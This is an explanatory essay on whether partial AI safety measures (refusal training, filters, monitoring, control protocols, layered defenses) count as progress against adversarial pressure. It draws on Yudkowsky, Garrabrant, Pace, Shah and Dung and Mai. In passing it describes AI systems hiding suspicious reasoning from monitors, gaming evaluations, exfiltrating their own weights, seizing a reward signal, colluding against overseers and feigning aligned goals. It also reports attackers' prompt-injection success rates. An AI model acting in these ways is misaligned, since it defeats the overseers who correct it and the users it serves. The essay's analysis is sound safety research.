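# Which partial safety measures count as progress against an adversarial worst case

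## What a partial measure is and what it is up against

To keep their models from causing harm, AI developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, try to remove dangerous knowledge, screen what they write before users see it, watch for signs of misconduct and limit what they can do on their own. None of these technical safeguards works every time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research written with advisers from more than 30 countries, reports that developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from doing even well-known and plainly harmful things, such as giving users instructions for committing crimes. A partial measure is a safeguard known to fail in some cases even when it works as designed. Its value depends a good deal on whether anything is searching for those cases.

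Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the difference a search makes with an example in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, MIRI's fictional dialogue about computer security. A computer accepts inputs one kilobyte (8,000 bits) long, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. Of these, 10¹⁰⁰ make the machine do something its designer never intended. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but a random input has only a 10⁻²³⁰⁰ chance of being one of them. Testing a billion random inputs a second for the whole age of the universe would cover about 4 × 10²⁶ inputs and produce around 10⁻²²⁷³ expected failures, so ordinary testing would never turn up a fault.

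An attacker searches for failing inputs instead of drawing inputs at random. An idealized attacker who wants one particular failing input, and who can learn after each one-bit change whether it was right, needs at most 8,000 trials, one for each bit. At a billion trials a second, this takes eight millionths of a second. Real attackers get much poorer feedback, but they may understand how the machine works, which lets them skip most of the possibilities, and they can use any of the 10¹⁰⁰ failing inputs. So the failure rate that a developer measures in ordinary use is very weak evidence of the failure rate under a search.

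Yudkowsky's security expert adds that the optimization matters more than the adversary. Optimization pressure means any search that selects for the outcomes a measure exists to prevent. It can occur without malice or even a mind. The searcher's intelligence makes no difference if a system has no failing inputs, but otherwise the danger depends on how strong the search is and where it is directed. In the adversarial worst case, the strongest search the stated threat allows is directed at the measure's weakest spot.

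The words "within the stated threat" matter because no safeguard withstands everything. Security engineers write down a threat model, which sets out what a system guarantees, against whom and under what conditions. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue that the negative guarantees (the threats a system does not protect against) are as important as the positive ones. A filter that stops amateurs is a partial measure with an honest threat model if its developers make no claim about professionals, but it is a hazard if they sell it as protection against everyone.

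### Where the pressure comes from

The most familiar searcher is a person. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, groups AI risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. It defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing a system to cause harm that its developer does not want. Such a user chooses how to word the request, can try again after a refusal, and can share whatever works.

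Attackers can gain a lot just by trying repeatedly. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) collected developers' figures on prompt injection, in which attackers give a model inputs crafted to get around its safeguards. The success rate gradually fell for major models released between the spring of 2024 and the summer of 2025, but attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of only 7 percent per attempt would produce that result. In practice the attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, and a rate measured on single attempts can make a defense look much stronger than it is.

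A model can also work against its own overseers. Shah and colleagues call this misalignment, which they define as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. For example, it might give confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny even though it has the information to know they are wrong. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include even biases learned in training, so a model need not be plotting anything to count as misaligned. In this case, the search for weaknesses in the safeguards happens inside the system they surround. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. These behaviors don't prove hostility, but they are abilities a hostile model would need, and they make passing a test weaker evidence of safety.

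The third searcher, the training process, is the easiest to overlook. Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps toward whatever earns a high score. Suppose the score includes a penalty for bad behavior that some check detects. Training can then raise the score by making the model stop behaving badly or by making it behave badly in a way that the check misses. Both changes remove the penalty, so the score doesn't favor the honest one, and the outcome depends on which is easier to reach from the model's current parameters. This can happen without anyone intending it. Human raters tend to like agreement, for instance, and models trained on their ratings sometimes pander to users, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to keep a monitor's verdicts out of the training signal, because the system might learn to hide the bad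 behavior instead of stopping it.

These sources of pressure can combine. In an example from the same plan, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it copy its parameters out of the company that holds them. Other failures involve no search for weaknesses. An AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Shah and colleagues treat such mistakes as a separate category and expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce them drastically, because no adversary is involved.

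### Kerckhoffs's principle and obscurity

Cryptographers had to settle long ago what to assume about an opponent's knowledge. In *La Cryptographie Militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. Three were practical: it had to suit the telegraph, be portable and be easy to use under strain. The most famous requirement is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy can capture it without causing trouble. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern form, in which security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put it as "the enemy knows the system." Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, quote Kerckhoffs as saying that everyone accepted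 the practical requirements but that the others, including this one, were in dispute.

The principle warns against obscurity, meaning protection that lasts only while the attacker does not know how the system works. A simple case is hiding a password file in an odd corner of a disk. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a design helps, since attackers must first work out what they are facing, but they object to relying on it. Concealment leaves flaws in place while giving the system's owners a false sense of security, and it keeps out people who might have reported those flaws. Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, adds that such protection is brittle because its owners cannot restore it once the secret is out, whereas a key is short and easy to change.

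Some security specialists are less severe. A post from CERIAS, a security research center at Purdue University, argues that obscurity is not bad in itself and works in many cases, and that people who publish flaws to force repairs often do damage. Yet it too warns vendors not to rely on secrecy as their primary protection. The two camps disagree about when to publish flaws, but they agree about design, and both would want to know how much protection a safeguard still gives once the attacker has learned how it works.

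AI complicates this. The designer of an ordinary program usually knows how it works and the attacker does not, but neither of them knows well how a large neural network works. Both learn about it mostly by giving it inputs and observing the outputs. A developer could publish every detail of a safeguard and still not know which inputs make it fail, so its safety would depend on nobody having found them yet.

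The other complication, which Hall and colleagues point out, is that disclosing the metric used to judge a system can make that metric easier to game. They find no good analogue for this in computer security. The risk of gaming may sometimes justify keeping checks secret from human attackers, but secrecy doesn't help against a training process. A check that feeds into the training score steers training from the first step, whether or not anyone outside the company has heard of it.

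### Five kinds of measure

In refusal training, developers train a model to decline harmful requests, typically by rewarding answers that human raters approve of. This changes the model's tendency to use its knowledge but does not remove the knowledge. Most of the pressure on this measure comes from people looking for requests that the training did not cover. Some also comes from the training itself, because raters reward answers that merely look good.

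Developers use unlearning to suppress a particular capability in a trained model, such as knowledge of biological hazards. They train the model further and try to leave everything else intact. The opponents are again people, and they are strongest against an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, because they can retrain the model as well as prompt it.

An output filter is a separate classifier that blocks harmful text before it reaches the user, and it is often paired with another that screens requests. Someone trying to misuse the model then has to get past both the model's refusals and the filter. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against both accidents and misuse, but note that they require more computing and that some attacks still get through.

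Monitoring means reading a model's actions, written reasoning or internal states to detect misconduct. It can catch human misusers, but it is harder to rely on when the model conceals its misconduct or when developers train the model on what the monitor reports. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues describe research in which feedback on a model's reasoning can lead it to conceal the suspicious steps while still producing the undesired output.

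A control protocol is a set of rules for using a model so that it does little harm even if it tries to. Shah and colleagues borrow the approach from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider, like an employee whom the company monitors and keeps away from its most sensitive assets. The rules may confine the model to an isolated computing environment or require a person to confirm its plans before it acts. The protocol has to withstand the model itself, which may look for actions that the rules permit and the overseers misjudge.

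### What people mean by progress

Calling a partial measure progress can mean that it lowers expected harm now. Expected harm is the probability of each kind of incident multiplied by the damage it would do, added up over all the kinds. How much a measure lowers it depends on how much harm the people it stops would have done, as well as on how many it stops. Suppose 1,000 people set out to misuse a model and a refusal stops 990 of them. If all of them are equally dangerous, expected harm falls by 99 percent. If the ten who persist would have done nine tenths of the damage, it falls by only 10 percent.

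Someone else may mean that the measure would still be worth having, in much the same form, as part of a full solution that withstood the adversarial worst case. Limits on what an AI agent can access plausibly qualify. A patch against one known wording of a harmful request does not, because it would be redundant in a model that resisted every wording.

Learning what fails can also be progress. Kerckhoffs defended the open discussion of broken ciphers against the charge that it was unpatriotic, and wrote that officers would stop making blunders only after they had learned the art of decrypting. Hall and colleagues similarly defend papers that describe attacks, because they lead designers to repair flawed systems and show everyone else what not to do.

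The history of anonymized data, which Hall and colleagues use as a case study, shows that a measure can be progress in one of these senses but not in another. For some time companies and governments thought they could safely publish personal records once they had removed names and other identifying details. Around the 2000s researchers re-identified people in data that organizations such as AOL and Netflix had released. The measure had not reduced harm for the people who could now be identified, but organizations learned from its failures to be more careful about what they published. Researchers also developed differential privacy, a mathematical framework in which the publisher adds calibrated random noise, so that the probability of any published result changes by no more than a fixed factor when one person's record is added or removed. That guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the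 method, so it counts as a lasting component.

A measure can reduce risk while leaving developers knowing less about a model, or do the reverse. If developers penalize a model whenever its written reasoning looks suspicious, they may see less misconduct for a while, and there may actually be less. But they may also have taught the model to keep suspicious content out of its reasoning, in which case they have lost a way to find out what it is doing. Publishing an attack does the opposite, since it increases risk in the short run but adds knowledge later.

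Much of the disagreement over partial measures comes from people using "progress" in different senses. A developer who calls a new filter progress may mean that fewer people will be harmed this year, while a critic who disagrees may mean that no lasting solution would include such a filter. Both can be right, and an attack that breaks the filter next year would not settle their disagreement.

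## The view that only removing an assumption counts

Every claim that a system is safe rests on assumptions, for instance that nobody can read a certain file or that a model will never hit on a certain plan. Yudkowsky thinks a partial measure makes real progress when it lets designers drop one of those assumptions. If it only makes an assumption harder to violate, the designers still have to outwit whatever is searching for a way through, and he expects them to lose once the search is strong enough. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, and Ben Pace, of the online forum LessWrong, have added related arguments.

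### From hiding a password to hashing it

The standard example comes from MIRI's dialogue. The simplest way for a computer to check its users' passwords is to keep a file of the correct ones. Anyone who reads the file can log in as any user, so a careful programmer might hide it in a special area of the disk, guarded by special code. Safety now depends on the assumption that nobody can read that area. Yudkowsky's security expert finds this disturbing because code that runs rarely is more likely to contain bugs, and an attacker may find a way to read the disk without going through that code.

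If a programmer encrypts the file, the computer still has to decrypt it to check a password, so it must store the key somewhere, and an attacker can steal the key too. The programmer could hide the key in a second place with its own code, so that the attacker has to steal two things. By the same logic, the programmer could encrypt that key, hide the key to it in a third place, and continue until there are seven places.

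Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each of seven hidden keys. If these chances were independent, the chance of finding all seven would be 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. But an attacker who has the encrypted file and one or two keys has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and the same method will reveal the other keys. Once the attacker has two keys, the chance of getting the seventh is close to 1. If the attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding such a method, the chance of losing everything is at least about 5 percent, however many keys there are. Each hiding place also needs more code, which may contain a bug that exposes the disk.

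Added complexity can do harm. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an entry on a website where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas about alignment, gives the example of Enigma, the German cipher machine. Its designers added a reflecting wheel that sent each letter back through the other wheels to scramble it again. As a side effect, the machine never encoded a letter as itself, which greatly helped the people trying to break it.

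Security professionals solve the password problem by having the computer store a one-way hash of the password instead of the password itself. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. It is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored string. An attacker who reads the file gets only hashes. Typing a hash at the login prompt doesn't work, because the computer hashes it again and gets a different string.

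Yudkowsky thinks storing only hashes differs in kind from hiding the seven keys. However well the programmer hides the keys, the computer can still reconstruct the password, and an attacker may be able to make it do so. A computer that stores only hashes cannot reconstruct the password, so its designers no longer need to argue about whether anyone can read the file.

The hash leaves other assumptions in place, and Yudkowsky recommends writing them down as plain facts, without words like "enough" that presuppose the desired result. One assumption might be that each password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to guess as a random pick from 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possibilities. Another might be that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. That could rest on limits of one guess per second on each connection, 300,000 simultaneous connections and a month of trying, or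 about 780 billion guesses. Under these assumptions, the attacker would have less than one chance in a thousand of guessing a given password.

A former security consultant who commented on MIRI's dialogue points out that limits on guessing apply only at the login page. A thief who has stolen the hashes can test guesses elsewhere as fast as their computers allow. The consultant considers passwords below 45 bits lost in that case, and thinks anyone with a password below 80 bits should feel uncomfortable. So the safety of users with weak passwords still depends partly on nobody reading the file. This gives some support to another reader's suspicion that ordinary caution and the deeper kind lie on a continuum. But the hash, unlike an eighth key, protects most users even against ways of reading the disk that nobody has thought of yet.

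### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* applies this reasoning to an AI system that searches for the best way to reach a goal. Suppose the system ranks option X highest, and its programmers add a penalty that rules X out. The system then takes the best remaining option, which is often the one most similar to X that the penalty doesn't cover.

In the entry's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it grows more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that. It then considers cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it starts planning to invent a new one. They penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to have a separate machine do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run advertisements so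 that people will take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, it goes back to helping with the garbage and seems to be behaving well. Then it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains so that they produce their own opiates.

The system maximizes a utility function Uᵢ in round i, and its best attainable option Xᵢ is bad. The programmers add a negative term Pᵢ that covers the bad options they know about, so that Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ. The new best option looks acceptable until the system becomes more capable and can reach more options. The best option is then some Xᵢ₊₁ that closely resembles Xᵢ but that Pᵢ doesn't penalize. Each penalty rules out one group of options without changing why the system preferred them.

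The problem has three preconditions:

- The system chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search in which whatever favored X may also favor something similar.
- The domain is too rich for the programmers to list everything similar to X. In tic-tac-toe they could check every square and be sure that no other works like the center, but they can't check every chemical or trick that works like heroin.
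- The system lacks an exact definition of what the programmers value. The designers of a chess program can define a win exactly, so they don't need endless patches even though they can't list all the good moves.

People behave this way too. When a government outlaws a profitable scheme, businesses often move to the nearest one that is still technically legal. *Security Mindset*, a 2022 essay by a specialist with more than twenty years' experience attacking and defending computer systems, describes a client whose website failed the same test every year because a flaw let outsiders insert code into pages that other people would view. The client kept writing more elaborate filters against the tester's latest attack, and the tester kept finding variations that got through. The proper fix, which would have stopped all the variations, was to encode whatever users submitted so that browsers would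 display it instead of running it.

Arbital therefore recommends that a powerful system choose only from strategies that people have approved, rather than from all strategies that aren't forbidden. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented on the entry that he agreed with most of the reasoning but didn't expect the problem to arise. He thought a design that maximizes an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions was so plainly doomed that reasonable people wouldn't pursue it. Yudkowsky answered that advanced systems, including the ones Christiano proposed, which would choose actions based on their overseers' approval, would probably end up maximizing something over a rich space of options anyway.

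Christiano was right about that design, since the developers of today's language models don't write out a utility function and patch it by hand. But the preconditions apply to any search, whoever runs it. A user who keeps rewording a refused request is searching through more possible wordings than anyone could list, and the model has no exact definition of harm to judge each new wording by.

### Small errors and strong searches

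In *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), Garrabrant explains why a system that is nearly right may still be far from safe. He considers random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw exceeds 4 about 0.003 percent of the time (his figure of 0.006 percent matches the chance of landing beyond 4 in either direction). But the largest of 1,000 draws exceeds 4 about 3 percent of the time, the largest of 10,000 about 27 percent, and the largest of 100,000 about 96 percent. If a number above 4 stands for a disaster, using the system to find the best of 100,000 options would almost guarantee one.

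Garrabrant also shows that a strong search is sensitive to small errors in its target. In the example, a search draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps the one farthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the winner is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1, and moving the target to 0.501 makes hardly any difference. With a million draws, some numbers fall within about a millionth of each end. The winner is then almost certainly close to 1, because 1 is 0.501 away from the target and 0 is only 0.499 away. An error of 0.002, which puts the target at 0.501, makes the winner almost certainly close to 0 instead.

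He wants researchers to understand AI systems as deeply as engineers understand steam engines and rockets. He does not ask for certainty that a system is safe, which he calls an impossibly high standard. His examples assume that the search can reach the extreme options. If the numbers stopped at 3, no amount of searching would produce a 4, so a firm limit on what a system can do may help even when nobody understands the search inside it.

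*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (Pace, 2019) argues that better visibility into a system may not make it more secure, even though developers can correct what they see. In its example, prison staff have inmates do maintenance work. The staff begin to watch office block 17, where they reward good work and punish plotting. The work there improves, but inmates who had planned to dig a tunnel in block 17 dig it in block 18 instead. The staff get more useful labor, but the prison is no harder to escape from. Similarly, researchers can read every number in a neural network but don't understand what most of the numbers do. As they come to understand the network at one level, harmful reasoning may move to a level they still can't follow.

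Pace grants that more understanding is usually good, and claims only that a marginal gain in transparency does not necessarily improve security. His example depends on the inmates wanting to escape, but an AI system may have nothing to hide. It also depends on the inmates knowing which block the staff watch. If the staff picked a block at random each day, they could announce this policy and still make tunneling risky everywhere, because the day's choice would stay secret, like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle.

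### Odds and percentage points

Someone could accept all this and still think a small improvement is better than none. Yudkowsky replies in a sequel to the dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). In the sequel, a company plans to build drones that will buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr. Topaz, sees no reason to think about security until he has a prototype. An investor asks the security expert to advise him anyway, arguing that raising the chance of a secure system from zero to 10 percent would be very valuable.

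The expert replies that effort often multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. In this case the odds against success start at 1,000,000 to 1, and very tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1. The chance of success would rise from 0.0001 percent to 0.0005 percent, and both are effectively zero. The expert concludes that people sometimes have to give up on what they can't save.

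If the odds of success are *o*, the probability is *p* = *o*/(1 + *o*). Plotting *p* against the logarithm of the odds gives the S-shaped logistic curve of the title, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A project with a 15 percent chance of success has odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.176. Multiplying those odds by five gives about 0.882, a probability of 47 percent.

| Chance of success at the start | Chance after a fivefold gain in odds | Gain in percentage points |
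|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 46.9% | 31.9 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 33.3 |
| 90% | 97.8% | 7.8 |

How much a fivefold gain matters depends heavily on the starting estimate. One reader asked whether the expert could make a million predictions like this and be wrong only once. Suppose an investor is 99 percent sure that the expert is right but sees a 1 percent chance that the project actually has a 15 percent chance of success. The fivefold gain then adds about 0.32 percentage points on average, roughly 800 times what the expert's figures imply, and almost all of that comes from the possibility that the expert is wrong. The same reader cited PayPal, which succeeded largely because it could combat fraud, a problem its founders did not at first know they would face.

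The curve also describes a project that either succeeds or fails. It fits misuse less well, because stopping half of the people who would cause harm may prevent much of the harm.

### What the view concedes

Yudkowsky allows more room for weak safeguards than his standard suggests. His expert in MIRI's dialogue would hash the passwords and also build a file system that keeps attackers from reading the disk, in case the hash function has a hidden flaw. The expert would also salt the hashes. A salt is a random string that the computer stores for each user and combines with the password before hashing, so two users with the same password have different hashes and a thief has to attack each account separately. This gives some help to users with weak passwords. The expert would rather rely on two true assumptions than on one false one, and even says that shallow defenses, such as refusing "password"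 as a password, are often good ideas.

Yudkowsky gives these backups some credit, but only as additions to a main defense that designers have good reason to expect will hold by itself. They must also not make the system harder to understand or open new ways to attack it. The expert contrasts them with a stack of twenty amateur ciphers whose inventor feels sure that at least one will hold. An intern at the US National Security Agency would break the stack in an afternoon, since weak layers can fail together.

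### Banks and payment firms

Banks are an awkward case for this view because they have long lived with imperfect fraud prevention. A reader of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy said banks seem to reason that the money they lose to fraud each year is a tiny fraction of their costs, so they take some precautions but not the much more elaborate ones that security experts would like. Schneier on Security's *Mitigating Identity Theft* describes credit card companies similarly. They are liable for all but the first $50 of fraudulent transactions, yet they have plenty of business and are not overwhelmed by fraud. They put their effort into detecting and preventing bad transactions and almost none into proving who is holding the card.

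Yudkowsky partly anticipated this. His expert agrees that fixing bugs as they appear is sensible when a failure destroys nothing important. The drone company might have qualified if its drones carried only a little of its cash, if it could afford to reimburse every customer for a day's losses, and if it checked paper receipts daily to catch trouble in time. Card companies nearly meet these conditions, because they can refund stolen money and they watch for fraud constantly. Their example is good evidence for partial measures where losses are bounded, repairable and quick to show up, but it gives little reason for confidence about an AI system that might do irreversible damage before anyone notices.

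The banks' record is also less impressive than their profits suggest, because card companies have pushed most of the actual costs onto merchants, according to Schneier on Security. *Security Mindset* makes a similar complaint about data breaches. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price quickly recovered. Consumers often bear the costs of such failures, so a company's survival is poor evidence that its defenses were good enough for everyone else.

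The consultant's argument also assumes that fraudsters will not suddenly become more numerous or powerful. A 2026 Schneier on Security article about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, says that finding and exploiting flaws now seems easier than finding and fixing them, but that AI will probably favor defenders in the long run.

### No hash for an AI's values

A more serious difficulty is that nobody has an equivalent of the hash for an AI's values, meaning a design whose safety wouldn't depend on training producing the right goals. At the end of MIRI's dialogue, Yudkowsky tries to state what such a design would need. He writes that some settings of a network's parameters would figure out how to kill the programmers, but that training on a loss function L would reach only settings in a region Q with properties P, and no region with those properties would contain such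 a setting. L, Q and P are placeholders, and he admits that the statement still falls short of the plain facts he wants. He later became more pessimistic. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky called it obvious that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem.

Nearly every existing safeguard therefore fails the standard when it is applied strictly, so the standard would not help a developer choose between a better filter and better monitoring.

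Work that removes no assumption can still guide research. According to Arbital, progress while nobody has the whole solution means building a library of ideas whose consequences people understand. One of its examples is AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically as maximizing a reward signal. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control the signal, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of it than by doing what they wanted. Because the definition was exact, nobody could dismiss this problem by reinterpreting the design. The discovery did not make any deployed system safer, but it counts as progress in the sense of learning what fails.

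Cataloging failures may also lead to better fixes. In *Security Mindset*, the tester calls lists of forbidden inputs useless but recommends making them anyway, because the software industry tried many wrong fixes for the website flaw before people understood the right one. After years of looking, the tester found ways to make roughly 80 percent of web vulnerabilities impossible for developers to introduce, often by removing a dangerous feature. The tester expects alignment to be far harder, partly because the first real failure might kill the people who would have learned from it.

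Designers can sometimes remove an assumption about an AI system without knowing how to give it good values. When Yudkowsky was discussing a system that might improve itself overnight, someone told him that such rapid gains seemed unlikely. He answered that the design shouldn't depend on anyone's guess about speed. However fast it improved, the system could measure its gains and suspend itself past a set threshold until a programmer had checked the change. The measurement might still fail, but safety would no longer depend on a human operator reacting faster than the AI.

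Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, doubted that developers would need this much rigor. In a comment on Pace's essay he listed ways in which humanity might never face a powerful adversarial search. People might agree not to build dangerous systems, capable systems might turn out not to have explicit goals, or each generation of safe systems might help design a slightly smarter one. Perhaps quick fixes would even be enough, though he disliked that argument because it was unclear what counted as one. If he is right, developers need very low failure rates but not security against the adversarial worst case. (Other critics deny that a training process is an adversary at all.)

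A commenter defending MIRI's position replied that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating such an adversary, and thinks this is most of the difficulty. Shah accepted that a design that doesn't rely on avoiding one would be better, other things being equal, but thought it would take much more time, which developers may not have. He hoped instead that AI systems would fail in non-catastrophic ways that showed developers what they had overlooked. Yudkowsky holds that developers must get important parts of the design right the first time, so a plan that relies on surviving early failures contains the kind of assumption he wants to remove.

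## The view that stacked, imperfect layers count

Yudkowsky credits weak safeguards only as backups to a main defense that should hold by itself. AI developers have no such defense, so many of them use a more forgiving standard and count a partial measure if it lowers the chance that every safeguard will fail at once. This approach, called defense in depth, uses several protections so that the system stays safe even if some of them fail. Engineers often picture the protections as slices of Swiss cheese, an image from the psychologist James Reason's work on accidents. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up.

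Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that no single brilliant insight will solve AI safety, just as none solved computer security. He says developers will need many protections and have to start building them early, because a discovery is of little use without the infrastructure to apply it. Finding flaws in software, for instance, wouldn't help much if vendors had no secure way to send out fixes. Adoption is also slow. Researchers knew about weaknesses in the hash function MD5 in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

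The leading AI companies say much the same. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that no single intervention is likely to be the solution, and that "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." The company models this approach on aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. It trains its systems to follow safety values and resist hostile inputs, then adds monitoring after release and information security. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar stack around one of its strongest models. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests, added classifiers that block harmful exchanges as they happen, and analyzes patterns of misuse afterward. It concedes that each mechanism is imperfect and that probably no model can ever be fully robust, but says the combination makes this one very difficult to misuse.

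Spreading money across several layers can also be sensible, because the first year of work on a neglected safeguard often achieves more than the tenth year on a mature one. And some threats bypass a whole class of safeguards. A filter on a company's servers does nothing once a thief has copied the model's parameters, so the company needs information security too.

### The arithmetic of layers

The strongest argument for stacking layers is that the probabilities of independent failures multiply. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one technique that fails 1 percent of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the ten fail independently, and harm occurs only when they all fail, the probability of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, which is 100 million times lower than with the single technique. But if the failures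 are perfectly correlated, so that whenever one of the ten fails they all do, the probability of harm is 10 percent. That is the same as with just one of the ten, and ten times higher than with the technique that fails 1 percent of the time.

Real stacks usually fall somewhere between these extremes. One way to model this is to suppose that the layers mostly fail independently but that some rare event defeats all of them together, as a power cut might disable every alarm in a building. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, uses this approach for a pair of barriers. For *n* layers, the probability that they all fail is

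*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ

where *c* is the probability of the shared cause and *q* is the probability that a given layer fails when the shared cause is absent. Suppose *c* is 1 percent and each layer still fails 10 percent of the time overall, which makes *q* about 9.1 percent.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 1% shared cause | All fail, if perfectly correlated |
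|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 10% |

After the third layer, adding more barely reduces the risk. Reducing the probability of the shared cause to 0.1 percent would cut the ten-layer stack's risk of failure to about 0.1 percent, which adding layers could not do. Even a shared cause with a probability of one in a million would make the stack fail about 10,000 times as often as it would if its layers failed independently. MIRI's seven hidden keys had a shared cause of this kind, since one way of reading the disk exposed them all. Engineers try to make such shared failures less likely by building barriers that use different signals, technologies or power supplies.

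On this view, developers can't judge a layer by its own failure rate alone. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. Adding one that fails 5 percent of the time, but only in cases where the first also fails, leaves a joint failure rate of 5 percent. Adding one that fails 30 percent of the time, but independently of the first, leaves a joint rate of 3 percent. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer techniques that fail in unusual ways over techniques that rarely fail.

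### Seven techniques and their shared weaknesses

Dung, a philosopher, and Mai, a machine-learning researcher, then asked which of seven alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. Three of the seven adjust an ordinary language model with feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model does some or all of the rating, guided by written rules. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor.

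The other four work differently. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, developers train a stronger AI to reproduce the combined result, and the process repeats.

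Dung and Mai considered seven conditions that might defeat a technique:

- **High cost.** The technique makes a system so expensive or so limited that developers won't use it. Researchers call this cost a safety tax.
- **Capability jump.** AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden leaps.
- **Early deception.** Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
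- **Collusion.** AI systems that are supposed to check one another cooperate against people instead.
- **Emergent misalignment.** Narrow training, for example on writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many unrelated areas.
- **Hard evaluation.** Judging an answer is about as difficult as producing it.
- **Bad generalization.** A model behaves well in situations like those in training but not in new ones.

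In the table, a cross means the condition may well defeat the technique, a dash means it should not, and a question mark means Dung and Mai were unsure.

| Technique | High cost | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| RLAIF | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
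| Weak-to-strong generalization | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | – | – | ✗ | – | – | – | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | – | – | – | – | – | ✗ |

They based the table's entries on arguments and ran no experiments. RLHF, for instance, gets a dash for collusion because people give all the feedback, so there is no second AI to collude with. Debate gets a dash for early deception because mathematical results show that honest debaters can win under idealized assumptions. It gets a cross for capability jumps because a human judge might understand a debate between superhuman systems no better than a gorilla would understand one between people.

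The three cheap techniques share almost all their weaknesses. Five conditions threaten all of them, and collusion threatens two. Dung and Mai attribute this to the fact that all three use feedback to adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a huge body of text. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these problems but cost far more. Debate and representation engineering together cover every condition except bad generalization, though there is some doubt about the cost of debate. Dung and Mai therefore want more work on combining those two. They also suggest public funding for the expensive options, which companies racing one another are unlikely to pay for.

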